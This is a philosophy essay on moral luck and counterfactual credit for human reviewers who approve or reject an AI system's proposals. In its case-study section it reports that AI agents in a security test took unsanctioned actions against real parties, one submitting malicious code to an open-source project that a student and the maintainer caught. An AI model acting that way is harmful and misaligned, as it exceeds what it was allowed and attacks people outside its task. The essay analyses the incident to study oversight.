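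Moore objects to how philosophers use "luck" and "control". In ordinary speech, he says, a gunman who hits his target was in control of the killing, even though he did not control the wind. A person's success is lucky only if it is far from what normally happens, as when a freak gust carries a bad shot to its target. In this sense Sonia was in control when her rejection prevented the loss, since preventing such losses is the purpose of rejecting. It is harder to decide whether she was lucky, because a loss with a 1 in 100 chance is rare, but it was also exactly the risk the evidence indicated.

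This may be right about the words, but the corollary does not depend on them. It concerns whether we may judge two people differently when they differ only in things they don't control, and Ruth had just as much control over her rejection as Sonia had over hers.

Moore also argues from our feelings about harm. We resent people more when they harm us than when they only try to, and we feel guiltier when we have caused harm ourselves. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Another explanation is that we seldom know exactly what others intended, so we treat success as a sign that they were serious. Results would then help us judge how blameworthy someone is without making them any more so. They can't help us in this way with Ruth and Sonia, whose evidence and decisions we already know to be the same. The feelings may also come from outcome bias,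 the tendency to rate the same decision differently because of how it turned out, in which case they are poor evidence of what anyone deserves.

### Responsible for more, or more responsible?

Michael Zimmerman accepts that results can change the *scope* of someone's responsibility (what she is responsible for), but he denies that they change its *degree* (how responsible she is). When Ruth and Sonia both approve, Sonia is responsible for a loss of $1,000,000 and Ruth isn't, but they are equally to blame. When both reject, Sonia can count a prevented disaster among her achievements, but she deserves no more praise than Ruth. Swenson's *Luckily, We Are Only Responsible for What We Could Have Avoided* defends the same view.

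Andrew Khoury thinks that this concedes too much to luck. His argument is one of those that *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility* (Rolffs, 2023) criticizes. Khoury compares an assassin who shoots her victim with another who is only a brain in a vat, fed a perfect simulation in which he does the same. He argues that if they are equally to blame, they must be to blame for the same things, and they share only what went on in their minds. He concludes that people are responsible only for their *willings*, the mental part of an action. He sees no purpose in saying that the first assassin is also responsible for a death if the death does not affect how much blame she deserves, or what kind.

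Reviewers are sometimes almost like brains in vats, in that their decisions don't affect whether harm occurs. In Anthropic's experiment with a faked permission prompt, the dangerous command would not have run whatever the testers did. On Khoury's view, a tester who rejected it deserves the same praise, for the same thing, as a developer who stops a real command from wiping a database, if both acted with the same care and purpose.

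That seems right as a judgement of the two people. But Rolffs shows that responsibility for results matters in other ways. The real assassin ought to turn herself in for murder and pay for the funeral, while the brain in the vat has to do neither. It also matters to the owner of a burnt house whether the fire was a natural calamity, an accident or arson. Rolffs proposes two concepts. *Internal responsibility* covers only willings and is free of resultant luck. *External responsibility* covers actions and their outcomes, and luck can affect its scope and degree.

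With this distinction, we can say that Sonia and Ruth are equally to blame for approving, but that Sonia, unlike Ruth, has obligations to report what happened and help repair the damage. Sonia's rejection creates fewer obligations, because a prevented loss leaves nothing to repair. It may still matter to the company whether it escaped the loss by luck or because someone did her job, since only the second is a reason to keep paying for the job.

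### Attempts and completed crimes

Criminal law seems to support judging people by results. In the United States, attempted murder usually carries a lighter punishment than murder, even if the bullet missed only because the victim tripped. American tort law, which deals with compensation, also treats negligent people differently depending on whether their negligence causes harm. H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, asked why a criminal should be punished less because an accident prevented the harm, when he may be just as wicked and dangerous as one who succeeds.

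Some lawyers share his doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws for American states, prescribes the same punishment for attempted and completed crimes for at least some offences. The usual practice of punishing completed crimes more severely is weak evidence about blame, because lawmakers can have other reasons for it, such as balancing deterrence against privacy. The philosopher Henning Jensen thinks that people who take the same careless risk are equally at fault, but that blaming all of them as severely as those who cause harm would demand an impossible standard of care, since everyone takes some risks. A company could use the same argument to discipline only the reviewers whose approvals end in a loss, but it would have to admit that it was punishing some of them for bad luck.

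Compensation for losses is a better guide to how a company might use results. Someone has to bear a loss, and it can be reasonable to ask the person who caused it to bear more of it than an equally careless person who did not, even though this doesn't show that either is the worse reviewer.

### Control is a separate question

Fairness restricts praise and blame, but not every statement about what a person did. Nagel separates judging a person from judging that an event was good or bad, and lack of control undermines only the first. The careful driver who hits a dog is not to blame, but he did hit it, and an account of the accident that left him out would be false. Similarly, the engineers' replay shows that Sonia's rejection saved the company $1,000,000 and that Ruth's cost it $2,000. Ruth could object to a bonus based on these figures, but she can't say the figures themselves are unfair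 to her.

An argument by Matthew Talbert helps separate the two questions. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim. In one version either shot alone would have killed him, and in another it took both. Theories of causation disagree about in which version each assassin contributed more to the death. But someone who changed her mind about causation would not conclude that one of the assassins was more wicked than she had thought. Talbert infers that how much a person contributed to a result makes no difference to how blameworthy she is. But measuring a reviewer's control does require knowing what her decision contributed and what would have happened without it.

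The argument from luck therefore does not show that the expected difference is the better measure of control. Someone might still prefer it because we usually don't know the realized difference after a rejection, but that objection is about evidence rather than fairness.

### Luck in what a reviewer is sent

Judging reviewers by the expected difference removes resultant luck from their scores, but it leaves circumstantial luck. Suppose the AI system in Sonia's department makes risky proposals. She receives 100, each with a 1% chance of losing the million, and correctly rejects them all. Ruth, in another department, receives 100 proposals, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the same loss, and correctly approves them all. Sonia's total expected difference is 100 × $8,020 = $802,000 and Ruth's is zero, even though each would have made the same decisions in the other's place.

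Khoury's handbook chapter *Moral Luck* repeats a similar example about two judges equally open to corruption. Somebody offers a bribe to only one of them. That judge takes it and faces harsh judgement, while the other may face none. The corollary of the Control Principle rules out treating the judges differently. For the same reason, it rules out giving Sonia more credit than Ruth, though neither woman's score depends on how anything turned out.

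Skill does not protect a reviewer from this kind of luck. If Tom also receives 100 of the risky proposals and decides each one by tossing a coin, he can expect to avert 100 × $4,010 = $401,000 of harm, and he scores far above Ruth, who made no mistakes.

One remedy resembles Philip Swenson's proposal about desert. In his example, Alice finds a drowning child and rescues him, while Claire, who would probably have done the same, takes a similar walk and meets nobody. It looks unfair that only Alice had the chance to earn praise, but she also risked blame. Suppose she was 90% likely to attempt the rescue, and would earn 10 units of praise for trying and 90 units of blame for not trying. Her expected score on finding the child was then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as Claire's.

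A company could build a similar balance into its scores by subtracting what a typical reviewer achieves on the same proposals. Suppose typical reviewers approve all of the safe proposals and reject 90% of the risky ones, for an average expected difference of $7,218 per risky proposal. Rejecting a risky proposal then scores $8,020 − $7,218 = $802, and approving one scores −$7,218. A typical reviewer's scores on risky proposals average to zero, so she gains no advantage from being sent them. But Sonia is better than typical, and her 100 rejections score $80,200 more than Ruth's approvals.

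Another remedy is to estimate how each reviewer would do on the same mix of proposals, say half risky and half safe, which removes the remaining gap. Ruth and Sonia would each avert $8,020 per risky proposal and change nothing on the safe ones, for an average of $4,010 per proposal. Tom would avert $4,010 per risky proposal but lose about $950 per safe one by rejecting half of them, for an average of about $1,530.

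| Reviewer | Proposals received | Total expected difference | Total after subtracting a typical reviewer's | Average per proposal on the same mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who decides well | 100 safe | $0 | $0 | $4,010 |
| Sonia, who decides well | 100 risky | $802,000 | $80,200 | $4,010 |
| Tom, who tosses a coin | 100 risky | $401,000 | −$320,800 | $1,530 |

Only the last column gives Ruth and Sonia the same score, and it does so by crediting Ruth for rejecting proposals she never saw. Zimmerman deals with circumstantial luck in a similar way, holding people responsible for what they would freely have done in other situations. Khoury points out that a person would freely have done almost anything, good or bad, if things outside her control had been different, so this approach makes everyone about as blameworthy and as praiseworthy as it is possible to be. A company can avoid that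 result by choosing a limited mix of realistic proposals. The average over that mix would fairly compare how well Ruth and Sonia decide, but it would not measure the harm Ruth averted in her own job, which was none.

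## Does a reviewer exercise control by rejecting something that would have done no harm?

When Ruth rejected a proposal that would have earned $2,000, she controlled whether the AI system carried it out, but not whether the company suffered a loss, because the proposal would not have caused one. Her rejection was a false alarm, though her evidence justified it.

Other rejections look the same in the company's books but differ in what would have followed an approval. Suppose a proposal is a bank transfer that would have lost the million, except that the bank's own fraud check would have blocked it. The check is a *backup*, a later safeguard that would have stopped the harm. Rejecting the transfer changes nothing, so the realized difference is zero. The expected difference depends on how good the check is. If it blocks 90% of harmful transfers and no good ones, a rejection has an expected difference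 of

0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 2,000 = −$980

and a reviewer who knows about the check should approve. Rejecting pays on average only if the check misses more than about 20% of harmful transfers.

Or suppose the proposal would start a process that draws a random number and loses the million on one draw in 100. If the reviewer rejects the proposal, the process never draws a number, and there may be no fact about what it would have been. The expected difference is still +$8,020, but there may be no realized difference.

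A false alarm can also be the reviewer's fault. Suppose the proposal was harmless and she could have found that out by reading the system's logs for ten minutes. The expected difference is +$8,020 on the evidence she read and −$2,000 on the evidence she could have read. Which evidence should count is a separate dispute. If the logs always show whether a proposal is harmful, reading them gains an average of $1,980 per proposal, which she otherwise gives up by rejecting the harmless ones too. She should have read them unless ten minutes of her time costs more than that.

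| What approving would have led to | Realized outcome of rejecting | Realized difference | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm, though the evidence pointed to danger | $0 | −$2,000 | +$8,020 |
| Harm, except that a backup would have stopped it | $0 | $0 | −$980 if she knows the backup is 90% reliable |
| A random draw that nobody made | $0 | Perhaps none exists | +$8,020 |
| No harm, as the logs would have shown | $0 | −$2,000 | +$8,020 on what she read, −$2,000 on what she could have read |

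### Prevention with a backup

Philosophers have a simple test for whether one event caused another. Collins, Hall and Paul explain in *Counterfactuals and Causation* that in the standard examples, both events happen, and the second would not have happened without the first. The matching test for prevention is that a rejection prevents a loss if no loss happens but one would have without the rejection. By this test, neither false alarm prevented a loss, which seems right. Rejecting the bank transfer didn't prevent one either, but that result is more doubtful.

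Michael McDermott raised this doubt in *Redundant Causation* (1995). In his example, someone catches a cricket ball in flight, with a brick wall behind the catcher and a window behind the wall. McDermott reports that nearly everyone first says the catch did not prevent the ball from hitting the window, because the wall would have stopped it. He then points out that, between the two of them, the catcher and the wall kept the ball from the window, and he asks which one did it. Most people then choose the catcher, because the ball never reached the wall.

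John Collins, in *Preemptive Prevention* (2000), replaced the wall with a second fielder. People are then more willing to say that the first catcher prevented the damage, even if the second fielder would certainly have caught the ball. Collins's explanation is that it is far more far-fetched to imagine a brick wall failing to stop the ball than a fielder failing to catch it. The fraud check in the example is more like a fielder, because it misses one harmful transfer in ten.

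These are cases of what David Lewis, in *Causation as Influence* (2000), calls redundant causation. Two potential causes are present and either would have been enough by itself, so the effect depends on neither. Lewis explains causation by counterfactuals, and he concedes that the simplest version of his theory fails here. In his new version, causation depends on whether changing when or how the first event happened would have changed when or how the second did. This helps little in deciding whether a reviewer prevented a loss, because a loss that never happened has no time or manner to change.

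The simple test also causes practical trouble. The reviewer and the fraud check each get a realized difference of zero for the harmful transfer, because either would have stopped it without the other. A company that added up these figures might get rid of both and lose the million. The figures are correct, but each measures the effect of removing one safeguard while keeping the other.

### Prevention without a threat

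If the backup fraud check had failed, the reviewer's decision would have determined whether the company lost the money, so perhaps she deserves credit for prevention. But the same reasoning can give credit for preventing things that were never going to happen.

Eric Hiddleston's *Causal Powers* (2005) contains a case that philosophers now call *bogus prevention*. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee in case an assassin has poisoned it. But the assassin has changed their mind and added no poison, and the person drinks the coffee and survives. Hardly anyone would say that the antidote saved a life. Yet if we imagine that the coffee was poisoned, as we imagined earlier that there was no fraud check, the person survives only because of the antidote.

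The two cases have the same logical form. The company suffers a loss only if the proposal is harmful, the reviewer approves it and the backup fails. Her decision is one change away from being decisive in both cases: with a harmful proposal and a working backup, the backup would have to fail, and with a harmless proposal and no backup, the proposal would have to be harmful. The pivotality model that Douer and Meyer describe counts how many changes would be needed to make someone's action decisive, so it gives her a score of one half in both cases and does not distinguish stopping a dangerous transfer from stopping a harmless one.

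Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock proposed that we may imagine a change only if it makes the situation no less normal than it actually was. Poisoning people is abnormal, so we may not imagine that the coffee was poisoned, and the antidote gets no credit. This restriction seems too strong for reviewers, though. A reliable fraud check normally works, so we could not imagine it failing either, and the reviewer who stopped the harmful transfer would again get no credit.

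Another repair is to consider not only whether there was poison and an antidote, but also whether the antidote neutralised any poison. It neutralised none. If we hold that fact fixed while imagining poison in the coffee, the person dies with or without the antidote, so the antidote did not save anyone. For a reviewer, the corresponding question is whether her rejection stopped a harmful process. In the bank example it did, even though the fraud check would have stopped the same process later. In Ruth's false alarm there was no harmful process to stop. This repair matches most people's judgements about both cases. It also distinguishes the catcher, who stopped a ball, from the bodyguard, whose antidote had no poison to neutralise.

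Even ordinary prevention may not be causation in the full sense. Hitchcock (2007) classes it as "parasitic dependence", which he considers interestingly different from standard causation, and he leaves open whether it is causation at all. In *Of Humean Bondage* (2003), he suggested that philosophers stop looking for the one causal relation and instead describe the many ways in which events can be connected. That advice suits the assessment of reviewers, because a company may need to know two separate facts about a rejection. One is whether it stopped something harmful, which is evidence that the reviewer can spot danger. The other is whether the harm would otherwise have got through, which determines how much worse off the company would have been without her.

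### When the result depended on chance

All these tests assume that there is a fact about what would have happened. Philosophers were once reluctant to rely on such facts. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, says that before about 1970 it was widely felt that nobody understood well enough what makes a counterfactual statement true. Robert Stalnaker and Lewis then developed formal theories. On their accounts, roughly, "if she had approved it, the company would have lost the money" is true if the company loses the money in the possible situations where she approves that are otherwise most like the real one.

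Alan Hájek thinks that chance is a problem for claims about what would have happened. In *Most Counterfactuals Are False*, he considers a coin that nobody tosses. If someone had tossed it, it might have landed tails, so it is false that it would have landed heads, and by the same reasoning it is false that it would have landed tails. Hájek extends the argument to almost all such claims. Modern physics seems to leave a tiny chance that a cup you let go of will fly sideways, so strictly speaking it is false that a cup would have fallen if you had let go of it, though it is true that it would very probably have fallen.

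For the process that draws a random number, this makes it false both that approving it would have led to the loss and that approving it would have led to the $2,000 gain. The realized difference requires one of those claims to be true. On Stalnaker's theory one of them must be, but if nothing determines which, an auditor still can't calculate the realized difference. The expected difference can be used on either view, because it requires only that approving would have brought a 1% chance of the loss.

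If Hájek is right about the cup, the realized difference is hard to define after every rejection, even the rejection of a command that would almost certainly have wiped a database. Where the process itself is chancy, we can replace the realized difference with an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their chances given all the facts at the time of the decision. When the chance of damage is 99.9999%, this average is almost exactly what we would have called the realized difference. It is +$8,020 for the random draw and −$2,000 for Ruth's proposal, which was harmless all along.

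Some chance events happen whatever the reviewer decides. Suppose she rejects a proposal to buy shares, and their price collapses overnight. It seems that the company would have lost money if she had approved, even though the collapse was a matter of chance. Similarly, in a well-known example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, you decline a bet on heads, the coin lands heads, and it seems that you would have won. This reasoning works only if accepting the bet would not have affected the toss. A small purchase probably would not have affected the share price, but the random-number process would not have run without approval.

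One faithful replay of a rejected proposal in a copy of the company's systems therefore shows what the proposal would have done only if the outcome was already fixed, as with a command that deletes a particular folder. If the outcome depends on a fresh random draw, one replay shows only what happened in that replay. Ten thousand replays would put the chance of the loss at about 1%, with a standard error of about a tenth of a percentage point. That gives a good estimate of the expected difference, but no number of replays can show which number the original process would have drawn.

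### Is lowering a risk itself a benefit?

Ruth might say that she did the company some good by removing a risk, even though the proposal she rejected would have done no harm. Her claim depends on whether a risk can be bad for someone even if the harm never happens.

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Beth plausibly wrongs Adam, but it is less clear that she harms him. Rowe uses the name *Risk Harm Thesis* for the claim that imposing a risk can itself be a harm, and lists Claire Finkelstein, John Oberdiek and Adriana Placani among its defenders.

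The question matters in law. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, collect statements by scholars that tort law requires harm, including Finkelstein's that in tort "there can be no damages if no one has been harmed". In *Is risk a harm?* (2003), Finkelstein asks how we should think about a reckless driver, a drunk surgeon or an exhausted pilot who endangers people without injuring anyone. If risk is a harm, they have harmed the people they endangered.

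The case for the thesis can take this form:

1. To harm someone is to set back one of her interests.
2. People have an interest in not being at risk, as well as an interest in not being injured.
3. Imposing a risk sets back this interest even if no injury follows.
4. So imposing a risk harms people, and removing one benefits them.

Critics can accept the first premise and still ask how to tell whether an interest has suffered. One could compare Adam's situation with how it was before Beth drove past, or with how it would have been if she had stayed at home. The title of *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (2003), by Stephen Perry (not the Perry who co-wrote *Negligence Without Harm*), refers to these two comparisons. Neither seems to show a loss, because Adam gets home at the same time and in the same health.

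A defender of Finkelstein can reply that this considers only Adam's body and his evening. People will pay to reduce risks, and Adam would choose the safer of two streets that differed only in how many drunk drivers used them. That supports the second premise. But he would choose it because he doesn't want to be hit. If his interest in avoiding risk comes entirely from his interest in avoiding injury, including both counts the same interest twice.

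The running example, without the $2,000 gains, shows how large the error of counting both risks and losses could be. A company faces 100 separate risks, each a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000. One loss occurs, as one would expect, and the company is $1,000,000 poorer. If each exposure also counted as a harm worth its expected cost of $10,000, the 100 exposures would add another $1,000,000, and the total would be twice the loss in the company's accounts. A reviewer's score should therefore include either the risk she removed or the losses she averted, but not both.

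Oberdiek and Placani avoid double counting by connecting risk with other interests. Oberdiek argues that risk reduces people's autonomy by closing off safe options. A trap on a path takes away a safe route even from someone who happens to walk the other way. Placani argues that deliberately imposing a risk on people who have not consented can set back their interest in dignity. Both arguments could apply to an AI's proposal that would endanger patients or workers, but they have little force when a company only stands to lose money.

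Rowe attacks the third premise, arguing that a risk by itself does not interfere with a person's life in the way that a harm must. The strength of this objection depends on what a risk is. It might be a frequency, such as the share of similar drives that end in an accident. But Adam's evening belongs to many groups of similar cases, with different accident rates, and it is hard to see how belonging to a group could make him worse off. Perry has made this kind of objection. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, similarly concludes that imposing risk in the frequency sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm.

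Risk might instead be a matter of evidence. Then the proposal Ruth rejected was risky relative to what she knew and harmless relative to what the engineers later found out, and she could have removed the risk just as well by reading their report. Or risk might be a real physical chance, as it is in the random draw. This kind of risk seems the most likely to be bad in itself, because it exists whatever anyone believes. But Ruth's false alarm removed no risk of this kind, because the proposal was never going to lose the million. So even if Finkelstein's conclusion is right for real chances, it supports crediting only the reviewer who stopped the random draw, not Ruth.

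Being at risk can also have ordinary financial costs. Suppose the company's insurer would have charged $500 to cover Ruth's proposal for a day. Rejecting the proposal saves that $500 for certain, and the realized difference becomes −$1,500. This saving counts without the Risk Harm Thesis, because the company would actually have paid the money.

We may also be able to reward or penalise people for what they do about risk without first settling the thesis. David McCarthy suggests that the way we compensate people reflects a basic norm of holding people liable for imposing risks. Perry and Arthur Ripstein have objected that closely related ideas do not fit negligence law. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, argue that these objections fail against McCarthy's theory. A company could likewise sensibly pay reviewers for the expected harm their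 rejections avert, without claiming that each rejection left it better off.

### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm. He found it odd that an attack would begin with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellites, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later called his judgement a fifty-fifty guess at best. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

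People often call Petrov the man who saved the world. By the simple counterfactual test, this is true only if reporting the warning as genuine would have led to a Soviet launch. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his report would have gone to senior commanders and perhaps to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations insisted that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several sources. If so, ground radar was a backup, and it would have shown no incoming missiles. But Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, described the Soviet system of the time as geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly.

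There may be no definite answer to how that night would otherwise have ended. Frightened people would have had to decide within minutes, and whether they waited for the radar may have depended on chance. If Hájek is right, both "there would have been a war" and "there would not have been a war" could be false. In Collins's terms, the commanders look more like a second fielder than a brick wall. They would probably have caught the mistake, but it isn't far-fetched that they could have missed it.

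The expected difference can be calculated without knowing what Petrov's commanders would have done. Suppose, for illustration, that endorsing a false warning had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a nuclear war that killed 100 million people. Rejecting the false warning then averted 100,000 expected deaths, even if the commanders would in fact have waited. Petrov did not know the warning was false, so a full calculation would also include the harm from dismissing a real attack. That harm was probably much smaller than it first seems, because five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal and the country could still have retaliated after they landed.

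We can say with some confidence that Petrov lowered the risk of nuclear war. Whether he prevented one depends on what other people would have decided if the choice had reached them.

### The open-source maintainer

In a more recent case, from July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could solve cybersecurity challenges and had deliberately given them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, and the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused it.

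The code really was malicious, so this was neither a false alarm like Ruth's nor bogus prevention. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but that does not settle what would have happened if the maintainer had accepted the code.

Some safeguards might have limited the damage. AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff ended all the test runs within an hour. But stopping an agent does not remove code that a project has already accepted, and anyone who had installed that code by then could still have been exposed. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind, and would presumably have removed the accepted code too. These safeguards seem able to have shortened an attack, but not necessarily to have prevented it. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human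 vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student, Sinan Can Demir, noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer before the maintainer rejected it. Demir began to doubt his conclusion when others disputed it, then tested the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious.

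Unlike the fraud check, Demir was not a backup, because he had no power to reject the code and his warning could work only through the maintainer. Suppose that the maintainer would have accepted the code without the warning, and that accepting it would have caused $100,000 of damage. Then the warning and the rejection each made a realized difference of $100,000, because the damage would have happened if either had been missing. Adding the two figures would give $200,000 of averted damage when there was only $100,000 to avert. The total is too high because both were necessary, whereas in the bank transfer it was too low because either safeguard was enough. If the maintainer would have refused the code even without the warning, the whole $100,000 belongs to the rejection and the warning made no difference.

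Even the maintainer's share of the credit depends on what the refusal is compared with. Ignoring the submission would also have kept the malicious code out, because projects like this one do not normally accept a stranger's code until a maintainer approves it. The refusal may therefore have prevented no damage that ignoring the message would have allowed, though it may have prevented serious damage compared with accepting the code.

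## Whose probabilities count, at what moment and compared with what?

Expected differences depend on what is being compared, just as the value of the maintainer's refusal did. The $8,020 figure for rejecting the standard proposal assumes that the loss has a 1% chance of happening, that the calculation is done after the proposal arrives, and that nothing else would have stopped the proposal. Each assumption has reasonable alternatives, some of which make the figure negative.

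### Beliefs, evidence and facts

*Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that we use "wrong" in several senses. An act is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong were the person's beliefs true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong were the things that the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe true. It is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts. In the magazine's example, a man takes candy from a baby for his own amusement, not knowing that the candy is poisoned. He acts wrongly relative to his beliefs, but he saves the child's life.

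Expected differences vary in the same way. For Ruth's false alarm, the evidence-relative figure is +$8,020 and the fact-relative figure is −$2,000. The belief-relative figure depends on what she thought.

That makes the belief-relative figure easy to inflate. Suppose a fearful reviewer, Vera, believes that every proposal has a 5% chance of losing the million. By her own probabilities, each rejection is worth 0.05 × 1,000,000 − 0.95 × 2,000 = $48,100. If she rejects 100 proposals that the evidence shows to be harmless, she scores $4.81 million and costs the company $200,000. Her score gives no reason to trust her beliefs, and scoring this way would reward a reviewer for exaggerating. The score does show that she acts on her beliefs, which might be useful to an employer who doubted her sincerity.

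Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, likewise objects that a person's actual beliefs "could be crazy". She prefers to ask what a reasonable person in the same position would believe, what probabilities that person would assign, and what they would value. She does not require perfect rationality, partly because perfectly rational people would never get into many of the situations that real people face. The choice of values also matters when assessing a reviewer. A reviewer who is blamed for losses but gets no share of the gains may treat a forgone $2,000 as worth nothing, in which case her own values tell her to reject anything with the slightest risk. A company that wants to know what she is worth to it therefore has to use its own values.

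Mason discusses a well-known case from the philosopher Frank Jackson that gives a reason not to use the facts, even if they come to light. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and a choice of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If relief has a value of 80, a cure 100 and death −10,000, and relief is treated as certain, then prescribing A has a value of 80, while prescribing either B or C has an average value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10,000 = −4,950. Jill should clearly prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would in fact be better.

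A reviewer can face the same kind of choice. Suppose an AI system offers her two ways of moving a database. One would gain $2,000 and the other would lose $1,000,000, but she cannot tell which is which. She should reject both, because approving either one would lose $499,000 on average. Yet anyone who later compares her decision with the best option will find that it gave up $2,000, and she could have predicted this criticism when she decided.

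The philosopher Fred Feldman accepts the consequence that Jackson finds absurd, insisting in a case with the same structure that the right choice is whichever would actually be best. Mason concedes that the example alone does not refute him, and that people sometimes use "right" in his sense. If Jill later discovers that blood type determines which drug cures, she may say that prescribing B would have been right, because she wants to do better next time. A company's engineers have the same reason to study what rejected proposals would have done. But someone judging whether Jill is a good doctor, or Ruth a good reviewer, wants to know whether she chose sensibly with the evidence she had.

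### Estimates that improve with hindsight

A compromise might be to use the best estimate anyone has made so far, but this estimate approaches the realized difference as information grows. Suppose the system's log contains a warning for every standard proposal that would lose the million and for one in eleven of those that would not. Among 100 such proposals, the harmful one and nine of the 99 harmless ones have warnings. Given a warning, the chance of the loss is 10%, and rejection is worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 − 0.9 × 2,000 = $98,200. Without a warning, rejection is worth −$2,000. If engineers then replay the ten proposals with warnings, the estimate becomes +$1,000,000 for the harmful one and −$2,000 for each of the other nine.

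The average over all 100 stays at $8,020 if the original 1% was right. Each discovery only moves the individual figures further apart. A company that keeps updating a reviewer's score therefore brings back the luck that the expected difference was supposed to remove. Later evidence is still useful for checking whether 1% was a good estimate for proposals of this kind.

The estimate does not reach the realized difference if the outcome depends on real chance. Hájek's *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness and Counterfactuals* treats objective and evidential probabilities as two different ways to make sense of an action's consequences. The two probabilities are the same for the random draw, but Ruth's proposal was risky only in the evidential sense.

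### Evidence that nobody looked at

Suppose Ruth could have opened the log but did not. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes what someone ought to do given the evidence available from what she ought to do given the evidence available to *her*. A report locked in another department's files is available only in the first sense, but a log she can open with one click seems to be available in both.

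Scoring her rejection by what the unopened log contained would be a mistake, though. If Ruth and Sonia both rejected a standard proposal without reading their logs, and only Sonia's log contained a warning, Ruth would score −$2,000 and Sonia +$98,200. The $100,200 difference would come from log contents that neither of them had read.

A better method is to charge both Ruth and Sonia the average gain from reading the log, minus the cost of the time. For a log that always reveals harm, the gain was $1,980 per proposal. This log also gives false warnings, so the gain is 0.1 × $98,200 − $8,020 = $1,800, and each is charged that amount whatever her own log contained. This also fits Mason's account, in which the right action is roughly the one it would be rational to choose given one's *unavoidable* ignorance.

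Whether the ignorance was avoidable depends on the reviewer's workload. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a book on running AI systems that write software, describes skimming a code change as a cost-benefit decision and argues that shallow review is rational, even for someone who means to be careful, if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Sometimes they feel remote only because other people will bear them, and then skimming may be rational for the reviewer even if it is bad for the company. But if a company sends her 400 proposals a day and each log takes ten minutes, reading them all would take about 67 hours. She cannot be at fault for failing to do that, so the $1,800 is a cost of the schedule.

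### Which cases are similar?

People who have read the same evidence can disagree about a probability because they compare the case with different groups of past cases, called *reference classes*. American presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, according to Cameron's *The Presidential Veto*. But the rate was as high as 20% for very important bills under divided government, when the president's party did not control all of Congress. Both numbers are correct, but the second is much more useful for predicting whether a president will veto a major bill under divided government.

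The choice can change whether a rejection earns credit or criticism. Suppose the standard proposal is a payment. The loss followed 1% of all past payments, which gives the usual $8,020. It followed 3% of payments to new suppliers, which gives 0.03 × 1,000,000 − 0.97 × 2,000 = $28,060, but only 0.1% of payments that used a template approved by the finance department, which gives −$998. If this payment goes to a new supplier and also uses the template, a reviewer who wants credit for rejecting it can cite the 3%, and a manager who wants to criticise her can cite the 0.1%.

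Fok and Weld raise the same problem for strategy-graded reliance when they ask what information the expectation should use. Their simplest option is to compare the AI's general record with the person's. They also suggest adding details of the present case. For example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. Another option is to add the AI's recommendation, since a system's yes answers may be very reliable and its no answers much less so. They also consider adding the AI's explanation, but think this rarely helps unless it lets the person check the answer.

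A more detailed reference class is generally more relevant but contains fewer cases. The company may have made only five template payments to new suppliers, none of which went wrong, and five payments are too few to estimate a risk of around 1%. At the extreme, the class contains only the payment itself, so the frequency of loss is either 0% or 100% and the expected difference equals the realized one. A sensible policy is to use the most detailed class that the reviewer could have recognised and that has enough past cases to give a stable rate. The company should choose the class before anyone knows the result, when neither the reviewer nor her manager can tell which one will make her look better.

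### Before a proposal arrives

A company deciding whether to employ a reviewer has to estimate her value before she has seen a single proposal. Suppose it expects 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are like the standard example and 990 are safe and worth $2,000 each. It expects her to reject 7 of the 10 and, by mistake, 20 of the safe ones. The role is then worth

7 × 8,020 − 20 × 2,000 = $16,140

or about $16 per proposal, before her pay. False alarms matter a great deal to this figure. If she rejected 29 safe proposals instead of 20, the role would be worth −$1,860.

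Once the proposals have arrived, the company can assign an expected difference to each decision: $8,020 for each of the seven good rejections, −$2,000 for each of the 20 mistaken ones, and zero for each approval. If it could also learn what every rejected proposal would have done, it would usually get a very different total. There is a 93% chance that none of the seven would have caused the loss, in which case her 27 rejections cost the company $54,000. If exactly one would have, they saved it $948,000. A manager who waited for this information would usually conclude that hiring her was a waste of money, even if the forecast of $16,140 was accurate.

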